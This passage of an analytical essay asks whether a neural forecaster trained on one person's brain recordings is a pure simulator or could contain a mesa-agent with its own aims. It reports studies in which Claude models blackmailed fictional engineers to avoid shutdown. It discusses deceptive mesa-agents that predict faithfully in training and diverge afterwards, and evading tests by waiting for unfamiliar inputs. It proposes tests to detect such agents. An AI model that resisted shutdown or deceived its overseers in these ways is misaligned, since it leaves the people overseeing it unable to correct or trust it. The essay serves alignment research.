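or about 2 per cent. For the one-subject forecaster, both hypotheses predict the same reaching, so the suspicion stays at 10 per cent. It doesn't rise. The reasons for starting with a low figure are premises 1 and 2, and these apply equally to training on one brain or a million.

Training on a single hungry brain would no longer penalise a fixed hunger in the weights. That is a fair reason to be less confident in the starting figure, and could be a case for raising it. But removing the penalty doesn't reward that hunger, and always predicting that she will reach is simpler than having a want that leads to the same prediction.

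*Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) looks back on a series of posts about whether to think of language models as tools, agents or simulators. One test proposed in the wider discussion is to count goals. A simulator should typically produce many simulacra with independent goals, while an agent should typically have one coherent goal, and this difference should be measurable.

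The test is reasonable for a model trained on many people with different aims, although an agent could pass as a simulator by playing roles. It can't settle the one-subject case, because the data contain only one set of goals. A tape of a woman asking for bread contains the same coherent demand every time it's played, but the tape wants nothing. A forecaster trained on all 139 BrainWideBench mice could fail the test for the same reason, since its simulated mice would all be working for water.

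### Tests that might work on one brain

A better test would change the simulated brain and check which aims remain. Researchers would first need recordings of the volunteer both hungry and full. They could then start a rollout from activity recorded after a meal, or use a decoder to find the pattern that distinguishes hunger from fullness and shift the simulated activity along it. They could also change the input, for example by moving the bread or replacing it with a stone. The table gives the most likely explanation of each result, assuming rollouts stay realistic for long enough.

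| What happens in the rollout | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The simulated volunteer loses interest in bread once she is full, as the real one does | The want depends on her simulated state, so it belongs to the simulacrum |
| She makes the same reach even when the bread is gone | The network learned a movement without the want behind it |
| She finds new ways to get bread when full, but the network never had recordings of her full | The network is still simulating the only volunteer it has data on |
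| She finds new ways to get bread when full, and does so more often than in the recordings | Either the network underestimates the effect of a meal, or something in it favours bread |

Only the last result would suggest that the network has an aim of its own, and it is ambiguous. The useful measure is how much the network's behaviour exceeds the real volunteer's, because her own wants explain the rest. If the excess comes from an ordinary modelling error, more recordings from after meals should reduce it.

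A version of the coin-toss test would separate the two explanations better, because her appetite can't affect a random sequence. Suppose bread appears at random in half the trials. Researchers could count how often a rollout's simulated response to the next picture is the one that follows bread. If the network only mispredicts her appetite, bread should still come up in about half the rollouts. If it comes up in 55 per cent of 1,600 independent rollouts, that is four standard errors above chance. The researchers would then need to rule out more ordinary causes, such as a training set in which bread happened to appear more often, and repeat the test with other pictures and foods.

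Current models of single neurons don't forecast far enough ahead for the full hunger test. Thirst in the BrainWideBench mice might be more practical to test first. The mice earn water throughout sessions that average about 1.4 hours, so they are presumably less thirsty by the end. A researcher could start rollouts from activity recorded early and late in a session, then use a decoder to compare how much the simulated mice lick.

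Andre and colleagues found that networks trained on the start of a session had great difficulty predicting neural activity at the end, possibly because the recorded neurons don't stay the same. For the forecasting test, they instead mixed five-minute blocks from the whole session. If a simulated mouse licks less in late rollouts, the cause might therefore be reduced thirst or a shift in the probe.

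## What changes when the data have no author or narrator?

The electrodes record the volunteer's brain activity whatever she is doing, while an author writing a story about her would leave out nearly everything. If the author opens by mentioning that she has not eaten since last night, readers expect her hunger to matter because the author chose to include it.

A language model can learn the same expectation. Suppose hunger matters to the plot in 5 per cent of stories, and authors mention a missed breakfast in half of those stories but in only 1 per cent of the rest. Once a story mentions one, the probability that hunger will matter is

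0.05 × 0.5 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.72

The rise from 5 to 72 per cent comes from the habits of authors, not from the woman's body, and a model has to learn those habits to predict text well.

### Plots that change their characters

In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too. He gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that generating this requires modeling what Linda and David believe and want, and also modeling the story's implied author. David's ambition explains the reference, but Linda asks the one person competing with her because the author wants to give David a dilemma.

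Marks and colleagues use the term "narrative agency" for the possibility that a story steers its characters. An AI assistant might be helpful at first and then turn bad, as the chemistry teacher does in the TV series *Breaking Bad*, because the model is continuing a story of that type. The character wouldn't have intended the change, so even someone who understood its mind perfectly at the start could fail to predict what it would do later. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether to call this agency at all.

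There is better evidence that language models pick up roles from writing about AI. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that the model's later training would have encouraged that goal.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned from its training text, probably including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Further training on stories about well-behaved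 AIs and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

A more controlled experiment gives similar evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misbehaving AIs made the models misbehave more, and extra documents about well-behaved ones lowered their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later assistant training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

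### The experimenter as a very minor author

A recording of the volunteer's brain contains no description of her from outside, and no author chose what her neurons would do next to improve a story. It also contains no stories about AI for a forecaster to act out. If she watched a science-fiction film in the scanner, the recording would contain her reaction to the film's robot, so the forecaster would learn to simulate a woman watching a robot.

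Training data without fictional characters lack one source of unwanted behaviour, but real people also lie and bully. A forecaster trained on recordings of someone who does these things should simulate them too.

The researchers have a little of an author's influence, because they decide what the volunteer sees. Suppose every block of 20 photographs contains exactly 10 of food. If 10 of the first 15 have shown food, the last five can't. A forecaster with a long enough memory could learn to predict that no more food is coming, even if the volunteer hasn't noticed the pattern. Like a plot, the rule decides what happens to her without depending on anything in her mind. It would also spoil the coin-toss test, which needs a sequence that nobody can predict. Researchers can remove this rule, unlike authors' influence on a library of books, by choosing each photograph independently at random.

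### Asking for the same person, but honest

An author can also change a character by describing her differently. Suppose the researchers asked the volunteer to fast, but she ate a biscuit and now tells them she has eaten nothing. They want to know what she would have said if she were honest.

With a language model, someone could add the sentence "She had never been able to lie" to a story. A confession then becomes much more likely, although the honest version of the character never existed. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells an anecdote from janus about a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then got a better one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer, even though no such AI existed.

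The added sentence could still backfire. A narrator who insists on a character's honesty may be preparing the reader for a lie. The model might also change the facts so that the character never ate the biscuit and her denial is true.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar trick. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate Alice, a knowledgeable character, for most questions and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics came up. Neither character would be lying, but the user would be talking to Bob instead of Alice.

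A network that predicts the volunteer's brain activity has no input for the sentence about lying. Researchers can choose the activity that a rollout starts from, the stimulus, and, if the network was trained on several people, the label or fitted code that specifies whose brain to predict. Each choice has a slightly different effect from the one they intend.

They could start the rollout from a moment when the volunteer was telling the truth, but if she had nothing to hide at that moment, they would learn little about the biscuit. Switching to a more honest volunteer's label would simulate a different woman. Blending the two labels might produce a mixture of their neural responses, but there is no reason to expect that mixture to match how the first volunteer would respond if she were being truthful.

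If the network takes sound as input, the researchers could play a recorded voice asking the simulated volunteer to be honest. This comes closest to a prompt, since it uses words. But a prompt can also describe a character, which helps determine what she is like. The recording can only address the volunteer, who may go on lying just as the real one would.

The remaining option is to change the simulated activity directly, as in the proposed test that shifts it from hungry to full. Marks and colleagues cite work that changed language models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken traits such as flattery. The relevant patterns are fairly easy to find in those models, because a model can produce any number of examples with and without the trait. To find such patterns for the volunteer, researchers would need recordings of her lying and telling the truth about comparable things.

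What researchers learn from one volunteer might not apply to anyone else. *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2021) summarises earlier brain scans of people who had the chance to cheat. Activity in areas associated with self-control helped habitual cheats to be honest but helped habitually honest people to cheat. Strengthening that activity in a simulation could therefore lead to a confession when the simulation is of one volunteer and a lie when it is of another.

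Experiments on real brains have had mixed results too. In *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, researchers passed a weak current through the scalps of some participants. In one of the two conditions, 74 per cent of those who received one type of stimulation deceived, compared with 94 per cent of those given a sham treatment. In the other, the rates were 77 and 94 per cent, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Even where the result was clearer, stimulation changed behaviour much less reliably than an author can change a character by writing a sentence.

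### What people say to themselves

The recordings do contain some language, however, because people talk to themselves. Before she answers, the volunteer may silently rehearse "I haven't had anything", or picture the researcher's face if she admits to the biscuit. If the electrodes are in the right places, they record some of that activity.

Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments. Participants imagined saying sentences the researchers gave them while a decoder turned their brain activity into text. The researchers measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the intended sentence. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the rates for three participants were 14, 24 and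 33 per cent. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, tested on two of them, the rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they hadn't asked for. They had two participants count shapes of a particular colour on a screen, without telling them how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count, as they would if the participants were counting silently in words. Decoders of this kind use a language model to choose likely words, and that model might have put the numbers in order by itself. The researchers ruled this out by using a language model that treated every number independently of its neighbours.

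Freer thoughts were much harder to decode. When participants thought about something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the sentences were gibberish. The researchers didn't publish the sentences because they couldn't tell how well the output matched the participants' thoughts.

Decoding from recordings made outside the skull is less advanced. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average character error rate of 29 per cent with magnetic brain scans, but the volunteers were typing memorised sentences. Typing involves planning and moving the fingers, so the result doesn't show that a scanner can decode inner speech. For EEG, *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (2026) notes that nobody had previously published a test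 of the same deep network on more than one inner-speech dataset.

Some of a person's thoughts can be put into words even if the person never did so. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) scanned six people with fMRI while they watched short videos and later while they recalled them. A decoder converted the brain activity into the numerical features that a language model computes from captions. A program then started from a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly swapped and inserted words, keeping the versions whose features were closest to the decoded ones.

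About half the time, the resulting descriptions correctly identified which of 100 videos a person had watched, compared with 1 per cent by chance. For recalled videos, accuracy reached nearly 40 per cent in the best participants. Accuracy for watched videos stayed close to 50 per cent when Horikawa left out the brain's language network, so most of the information didn't depend on those areas.

This method could supply some of the missing narration if it were applied to a good enough simulation of the volunteer. But Horikawa says the decoded text is an interpretation rather than a direct readout of the mind, and that it also reflects the language model and the training captions. The caption writers were told to describe what they could see, not how it made them feel, so the decoded text rarely mentions emotions. It might include a loaf on a table but not that the volunteer wants it.

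A decoder also only reads the simulation. To influence the simulation, researchers might try inserting the activity that accompanies the silent thought "I should tell them about the biscuit". Kunz and colleagues found that words produce similar patterns in the motor cortex whether a person hears, reads, imagines or tries to say them, so recordings of the volunteer hearing the sentence might help to construct the pattern. No one appears to have tried this on a forecaster. If it worked, the simulated volunteer would have had the thought but could still decide not to tell them.

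### Is the self a character as well?

People often think about themselves. *When self comes to a wandering mind* (Lux, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2022), an fMRI study of 62 people, describes ideas related to the self as major building blocks of spontaneous thought. In *Brain decoding of spontaneous thought*, Kim, Lux and colleagues (2024) used personal narratives to build models that predict from brain activity how relevant a thought is to the person having it, and how pleasant or unpleasant it is. A recording of a volunteer's brain activity may therefore contain traces of a story she narrates about herself.

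Scott Alexander goes further and suggests that the self is a character. In his account, a baby's brain begins as a pure predictor of the world. Parents reward some behaviour and punish the rest, much as developers do when they turn a base model into an assistant. The brain learns to play a coherent, likeable character and eventually believes it is that character. Most of the brain would still model the world, and the character would take up very little of it. Alexander offers this as speculation and says it skips over many differences.

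If he is right, a forecaster of the volunteer's brain would be simulating another simulator, and "the woman who wants bread" might be a role that her brain plays. But a newborn cries for milk long before its parents have taught it to be anybody, so even if the volunteer's idea of herself is a role she learned, her hunger came before it. Premise 2 of the simulator argument, that nobody acts on the outputs during training, also fails for a brain from birth, because crying brings milk.

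Research on actors may offer a way to test the idea. Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019), in *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, scanned trained actors while they answered hypothetical questions, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as Romeo or Juliet. The paper distinguishes acting from everyday roles such as spouse or employee, which it regards as sides of one self. *The “Who” System of the Human Brain* makes the same distinction and discusses acting as a form of self-suppression. If an actor must suppress herself to play Juliet, her self is probably more than one part among many. But it could still be a part she has played so often that it has become her default, as the Assistant is for a trained language model, so the evidence doesn't refute Alexander.

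The actors also show how a forecaster could produce fictional people. A language model can write Juliet's lines without simulating an actress, but a forecaster trained on these scans could produce Juliet only by simulating an actress playing her. Likewise, if the volunteer imagined an honest version of herself, that version would exist only as one of her thoughts.

The narrator is therefore inside the simulated subject, at least in people who think in words, and Kunz and colleagues note that not everyone does. This narrator has much less power over what happens than an author has over a story. If an author writes that a woman confessed to eating a biscuit, she confessed. But the volunteer can tell herself that she is an honest person who is about to confess, and then say that she has eaten nothing. An accurate forecaster would have to predict both what she tells herself and what she says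 aloud.

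## Could an agent with goals of its own form inside the predictor?

janus calls a language model a simulator only insofar as it is inner-aligned, meaning that training has not given it some objective other than prediction. A forecaster of the volunteer's brain has to meet the same condition. A low loss can't show that it does, because training compares the forecasts with the recording and ignores how the network arrived at them.

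*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the risk is that its objective differs from the one used in training.

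Suppose a system is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and either would earn full reward. Finding out which it had learned would take a different maze, such as one with blue doors.

Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. But a large forecaster might run a search in only part of its network, so a wider sense of the word that includes this case is more useful here.

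### Copied wants, searches for accuracy and mesa-agents

If researchers found a search going on inside the forecaster trained on the hungry volunteer, the implications for simulator theory would depend on what the search was for.

The predictor might contain a copy of the volunteer's want. It would then have a rough working version of the process that leads her from hunger to reaching for the bread. It would compare ways of reaching, much as her brain does, and predict the activity that goes with the one she would choose.

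An agent that formed inside the predictor might be a search process with no aim beyond an accurate forecast. The network could try several explanations of the last ten seconds of the recording, such as hunger or a slipped electrode, and forecast from whichever fits best.

The network might instead be a mesa-agent, a mesa-optimizer with a goal about the world. For example, it might favour a future where people eat more bread, and forecast accurately only because further training would change it if it forecast badly.

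Only a mesa-agent would refute the simulator view. The view predicts copied wants, since a simulacrum with goals needs some process that pursues them, and it is compatible with any amount of search for accuracy. The difference lies in how the network chooses its output:

predictor: forecast = P(next activity | recording so far)

mesa-agent: forecast = the output o with the highest expected value of U(world), given that the network outputs o

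U is the mesa-agent's own measure of how good an outcome is. With a copied want, the value of bread affects which reaching movement the simulated volunteer chooses, whereas in a mesa-agent that value affects which forecast the network gives.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar distinction. It describes models by the "camera" they track and by how they use what the camera will show to produce an output. A text predictor's camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data, and a forecaster's camera is the electrodes. A predictor outputs what its camera will probably show next, while a deceptive agent's camera tracks whatever the agent values, such as the number of paperclips in the world, and the agent chooses outputs that improve what that camera will show.

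An agent inside the predictor might care only about accuracy, but over a long period. It might give poor forecasts now to make later ones easier. That gives it a reason to change what happens, so it belongs with the mesa-agents even though its goal sounds harmless.

### Why training might produce a mesa-agent

Evolution is the usual example of an optimizer that produced other optimizers with different aims. It selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet people have other aims and may decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offered this in 2019 only as an analogy, and it fits prediction poorly. Evolution selected brains for what their actions did to the world, so wanting food was useful from the beginning, but a forecaster's outputs don't affect the world during training.

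A more relevant concern is that the predictor may already contain most of the parts of an agent. People plan over hours and years, so a network that predicts them well will probably have some machinery for long-term planning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that training could repurpose this machinery to choose the network's own outputs, particularly if developers add reinforcement learning. A goal the network had only modeled in people would then guide its own outputs, and the predictor would contain a mesa-agent, meaning an agent with its own goals that formed during training.

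A search for accuracy could also produce an agent with its own goals. The same paper argues that any competent predictor has to manage its limited computation by deciding which parts of the world to model in detail, and is therefore a mesa-optimizer "in some capacity". Such a predictor might search for a useful algorithm and run one that has its own aims. It might also treat the rest of the world as a resource for improving its forecasts. An aligned agent would have a reason to avoid running a dangerous algorithm, but a pure predictor would not.

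#### The malign-prior argument

One strange route to a mesa-agent starts with an ideal predictor that assigns an initial weight to every computable process that could have produced its data. The weight is 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the shortest program for the process, so each extra bit halves the weight.

One explanation of the recording is that electrodes are picking up signals from a woman in a laboratory. Another is that somebody in a different, simpler universe is simulating the recording to influence whoever relies on the forecasts. If a complete description of the laboratory took 1,000 bits and the simulation took 990, the simulation would start with 1,024 (2^10) times the weight. More data would not change this ratio as long as both explanations predicted the data equally well. At some important moment, the simulators could then make their version diverge from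 the real recording, and the forecast would follow their version.

Here the aims would belong to beings described in one of the predictor's own hypotheses, but those beings would choose the output for its effect on the world. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. They suspect that the simplest way for a model to represent its camera is to consider every data stream that could be the source of its input, which would leave it open to capture. A model could avoid this by considering only physical cameras, but it would have to learn that restriction.

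I invented the bit counts, and nobody can calculate the real ones. Even if the argument holds for an ideal predictor, a trained network doesn't weigh every possible program. A network that forecasts calcium signals from 48 time steps has no obvious way to represent a distant civilisation. The simulators would also need a reason to care about one woman's motor cortex, and they might have one only if someone used the forecasts to make an important decision.

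#### A task the brain never performs

Unlike the volunteer's brain, a forecaster has to work out what her neurons are doing, because the electrodes miss most of them. Ten unrecorded neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. Only one of these occurs in her brain at any moment, but a forecaster that tracked every possibility would need a probability for each.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, note that data can typically come from a much smaller mechanism than predicting the data requires. One of their examples is a machine that repeats a 0, a 1 and a coin flip. It has only three states. But someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know which state it is in and has to revise a set of probabilities after each symbol:

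new belief in a state = P(the symbol appears and the machine moves to that state) ÷ P(the symbol appears)

An observer of this three-state machine can hold seven different sets of probabilities about which state it is in. After seeing 0 then 1, she knows that a coin flip comes next. After 1 then 0, the machine is equally likely to produce its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. The next symbol has a 50 per cent chance of being 1 after either sequence, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 if she saw 0 then 1, and has a 75 per cent chance of being 1 if she saw 1 then 0.

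A forecaster may therefore need abilities that its subject lacks, as Yudkowsky argued about text. That is a good reason to expect powerful inference inside it, but a system can make inferences without having goals. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden states from noisy measurements, can estimate an aircraft's position without preferring any destination. For a mesa-agent to form, training would also have to direct general problem-solving towards some outcome in the world.

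### Why brain recordings make one less likely

A mesa-agent predicts faithfully during training so that it can pursue its own aim afterwards, which means giving up something now for a later gain. Training on fixed recordings never rewards this trade-off, because the network's outputs don't change the recordings. Training on the network's own rollouts can weaken this protection.

Pursuing a goal would also take extra computation, because a mesa-agent has to work out the true probability, as a predictor does, and then decide whether reporting it serves that goal. Distorting a forecast raises the expected loss, but only slightly if the agent does it rarely. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 once in 10,000 forecasts raises the average loss by about 0.000015 nats per forecast, and an agent that waited until after training would not raise the training loss at all. Training therefore doesn't require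 a mesa-agent, but it wouldn't reliably remove one that had already formed.

Hubinger and colleagues put more weight on simplicity. A deceptive agent, which only pretends to share the training objective, has an advantage when that objective is hard to specify, because a simple goal of its own may take less to encode. "Predict the next token" is much easier to specify than "satisfy human preferences", which is very hard to specify even for a model that understands the world. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, which the deceptive agent must also do. They therefore consider predictive models the easiest case of inner alignment they know of.

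They are less confident about the camera, the model's representation of how its data is collected. A text predictor has to represent how people write, publish, collect and filter its data, and "do whatever gets you the most power" might be a shorter rule that produces the same outputs. They therefore suggest making data collection as simple as possible. A fixed set of electrodes sampled a thousand times a second is far simpler than the internet, so this risk should be lower for a brain-activity forecaster.

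Brain recordings also contain almost no information about the network's own training. To predict well for strategic reasons, a mesa-agent would have to know that training exists and that bad forecasts lead to changes in the network. Text contains a lot of information about this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts that language models will eventually learn it, because it helps them with text such as machine learning papers. The volunteer's recording contains no such papers. If she read one in the scanner, the forecaster would receive only her brain's response, and extracting an account of gradient descent from that would be extremely hard.

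More basically, an aim about bread requires some representation of bread. A network that predicts the activity of a few hundred neurons in the visual cortex may represent only patterns of activity, in which case it could have aims about little in the outside world. This obstacle would shrink if researchers recorded whole brains for years, or trained the same network on text as well.

A mesa-agent seems less likely to form in a brain-activity forecaster than in a language model of similar ability. This is an inference, because none of the 2019 or 2023 arguments was written with brain recordings in mind.

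### A guarantee for cautious imitators

A training method that rules out steering would be better than an estimate of how likely steering is. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves something close to this for a program that imitates a demonstrator's choices. The program keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes her. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading candidate assigns to it. Those minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program leaves the choice to the demonstrator.

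Suppose three candidates give the volunteer a probability of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.99 of reaching for the bread. The program uses the lowest probability for each outcome, which is 0.7 for reaching and 0.01 for not reaching, and consults her with the remaining probability of 0.29. If the 0.7 candidate is correct and the 0.99 candidate is a schemer that favours bread, the schemer can make the program consult her more often, but it can't raise the program's probability of reaching above 0.7.

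This protection lasts as long as the correct model stays among the leading candidates. Let w be the weight it starts with and α the threshold for staying on the list. The probability that it never drops off is at least

1 − α ÷ w

If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that is 99 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, and that the imitator consults the demonstrator less often over time.

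The proven limit on consultations is very loose. With two possible actions and the settings above, it would allow about 5 × 10³¹ of them in a row. The paper's simulated example needed far fewer. An imitator learned to request restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million candidate models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it consulted the demonstrator an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

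The guarantee assumes that the correct model of the demonstrator is on the list from the start. The paper calls this infeasible in many contexts, and it seems infeasible for a human brain. The threshold must also be below the correct model's starting weight, which nobody knows. For the strongest results, the world must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it.

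The program must also be able to consult the demonstrator at any time. A forecaster could use the volunteer's real brain activity whenever its candidate models disagreed, but only while she is being recorded. Researchers mainly want rollouts for situations she isn't in, such as after a drug she has never taken, when there is no real activity to consult. An ordinary neural network also doesn't keep a list of candidate models, so low loss doesn't give it these guarantees.

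### What researchers have found in trained sequence models

Shai and colleagues tested whether networks learn the kind of inference that a partial recording requires. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, on sequences generated by machines whose hidden states they knew. For each sequence, they calculated the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, then looked for those probabilities in the network's internal activity.

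One machine had three hidden states and produced three symbols. The ideal observer's probabilities for those states form a fractal when plotted on a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 internal values reproduced the fractal closely, even when the researchers fitted the map on only 20 per cent of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which probabilities went with which sequence, the pattern collapsed to a point.

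Another machine produced two random bits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. An ideal observer of this machine has 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations followed the distances between the ideal beliefs very closely (R² = 0.95), and followed the differences in next-symbol predictions much less (R² = 0.31). This information was spread across the network's layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

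That result matters for the volunteer's hunger, which barely changes the next 20 milliseconds. One-step training can preserve a distinction that doesn't affect the next step if it will matter later. The result makes a copied want more plausible, because the network would need to keep track of her hidden state, and it also supports the argument about unrecorded neurons. It provides no evidence of a mesa-agent, and Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network updates its beliefs. Their machines had only three to five hidden states, and they expect a network trained on language would have to compress its beliefs heavily.

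#### Learning a rule while predicting

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, provide the clearest case of a search for accuracy. They trained transformers to predict artificial signals, using squared error. In the simplest task, a fixed but unknown linear rule took each measurement to the next, so the network had to work out the rule from the sequence so far. In another, it received only part of the system's hidden state, which makes the task a small artificial counterpart of forecasting from a few electrodes.

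The researchers suspected that the networks fitted a model to the sequence by gradient descent, the same basic method that had trained them. For a single signal s with an unknown multiplier Φ, the quantity to reduce is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next s − Φ × present s)²

The signal 1, 0.9, 0.81 has a true multiplier of 0.9. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.5, one step of gradient descent moves Φ to 0.81 and a second moves it to 0.89. The network's weights stay fixed while Φ changes. Φ exists only in the network's temporary activity, and a different sequence would produce a different value.

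A network with one simplified attention layer performed one such step almost exactly. In a simplified six-layer network, replacing the learned weights with a formula that used 16 numbers instead of 3,200 for each attention unit lost almost no accuracy. As sequences got longer, the errors of full transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as they would for three and seven steps of a closely related algorithm. The next value also became easier to read from the network's activity with each layer, as expected if each layer improves the fit.

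These are mesa-optimizers by the wider definition, though they were not an explicit aim of the training. Their objective is to fit the input sequence, which is almost the same as the training objective, and they have no mechanism for preferring one future signal to another. Finding an optimizer inside a forecaster would therefore not be alarming by itself.

#### Planning a rhyme

Planning comes closer to ordinary goal-seeking. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems they inserted a new target word, and the model ended the line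 with it 70 per cent of the time.

Several teams tried to repeat this in 2026 on models that anyone can download, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) separates forward planning, which forms a representation of the goal, from backward planning, which shapes the words leading to it. It reports evidence of planning across 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the intended rhyme and checked whether the words before it changed too. Those words changed more than random sampling would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

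Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that information about the coming rhyme was present at the line break in three families of models and was clearer in larger models. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it there. In the others, changing that information had almost no effect, and the models kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. *Planning or Improvisation?*, published later that year, found no plan at the line break in the open models it tested. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic can fully check the original result, because the model and the analysis tool are proprietary.

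There is also a theoretical result about how far ahead such networks can look. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that searches a network of connected points and looks ahead by

1 + 2^(k − 3)

steps, which is 3 for four layers and 129 for ten. Gradient descent can find this solution, but the proof uses carefully chosen examples of step-by-step reasoning, which is a long way from raw recordings.

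Poets plan their rhymes, so planning rhymes would help a network predict poems. The "rabbit" result is consistent with a copied want, where the goal belongs to the poem's implied author, or with a search that merely makes the line easier to continue. It shows that a language model can choose earlier words to set up later ones, which a mesa-agent would also need to do, but it doesn't show an aim that outlasts the poem. Claude had also received assistant training, so the original experiment didn't test a pure predictor.

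### How small today's brain predictors are

None of these experiments used brain recordings. The studies of neural-activity predictors described earlier looked for visual features, realistic responses to silencing and patterns of memory. They didn't test for planning or internal search, so they give no direct evidence either way.

The difference in scale between neural recordings and language models' training data gives some indirect evidence. ZAPBench's recordings contain roughly 570 million measurements, many of them nearly the same as their neighbours. MVPFormer's full dataset contains about 6.7 million five-second periods. Even with 100 electrodes per person, that would be 670 million segments. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and one trillion is about 1,500 times as many.

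The networks differ in size too. In the mouse visual cortex network, the fitted readouts have about 34 million parameters, roughly 200 times fewer than a language model with 7 billion, though this count excludes the shared core. The readouts mostly store which features each neuron prefers, and it is hard to see how that could support a plan.

If only models with billions of parameters can reliably plan a single rhyme, a scheming mesa-agent in one of today's brain predictors is very unlikely. An internal search for accuracy is more plausible, since von Oswald and colleagues found such searches in tiny networks, and a forecaster that adapts to a new stretch of recording might already contain one. The predictors' small size is only a temporary protection, because the people who hope to emulate minds from recordings want much larger networks and much more data.

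### Telling a copied want from a mesa-agent

The earlier tests on one volunteer changed her simulated hunger and checked which aims remained. To identify a mesa-agent, researchers would also need to know whether an aim affects the forecasts themselves. The expected results below are inferred from the two ways of choosing an output.

| Test | If the network has only copied her want | If the network is a mesa-agent that favours bread |
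|---|---|---|
| Give it recordings of other people, some asleep and some who dislike bread | Its forecasts follow each person's own state | Its forecasts lean towards bread in all of them |
| Suppress the internal pattern that represents her hunger | Simulated reaching falls, and forecasts of random events stay accurate | Reaching may fall, but other forecasts still lean towards bread |
| Show bread whenever it forecasts a reach with a probability above 0.8, and let it learn this rule from its input | It keeps giving her true probability of reaching, even if that is 0.7 | It forecasts just over 0.8 |
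| Trace what its internal search compares | Actions the volunteer could take, scored by what she wants | Forecasts the network could give, scored by their effects |

In the test with the 0.8 rule, raising a forecast from 0.7 to 0.81 would reduce the network's accuracy by about 0.035 nats. Pure prediction gives no reason to make that change. Researchers would have to freeze the weights during the test, because otherwise they might train the behaviour they were looking for.

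As in the coin-toss test, a lean towards bread could also come from unbalanced training data. A mesa-agent might differ by leaning only when its forecasts had consequences, but it can do this only if its input contains some sign that they do. Given the same recording, a network without added randomness produces the same forecast whether or not a doctor will use it.

A mesa-agent might therefore pass every earlier test while waiting for an input unlike anything in training, such as recordings from a new type of electrode. Tracing the internal search is the only test in the table that could catch it beforehand. Researchers can do this for small networks trained on artificial signals, where they know which algorithm to look for. But they still disagree about where a language model plans a rhyme, and a forecaster's internal search might concern firing patterns that nobody has named.

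## Does it matter that the predictor wants nothing once it is made to act?

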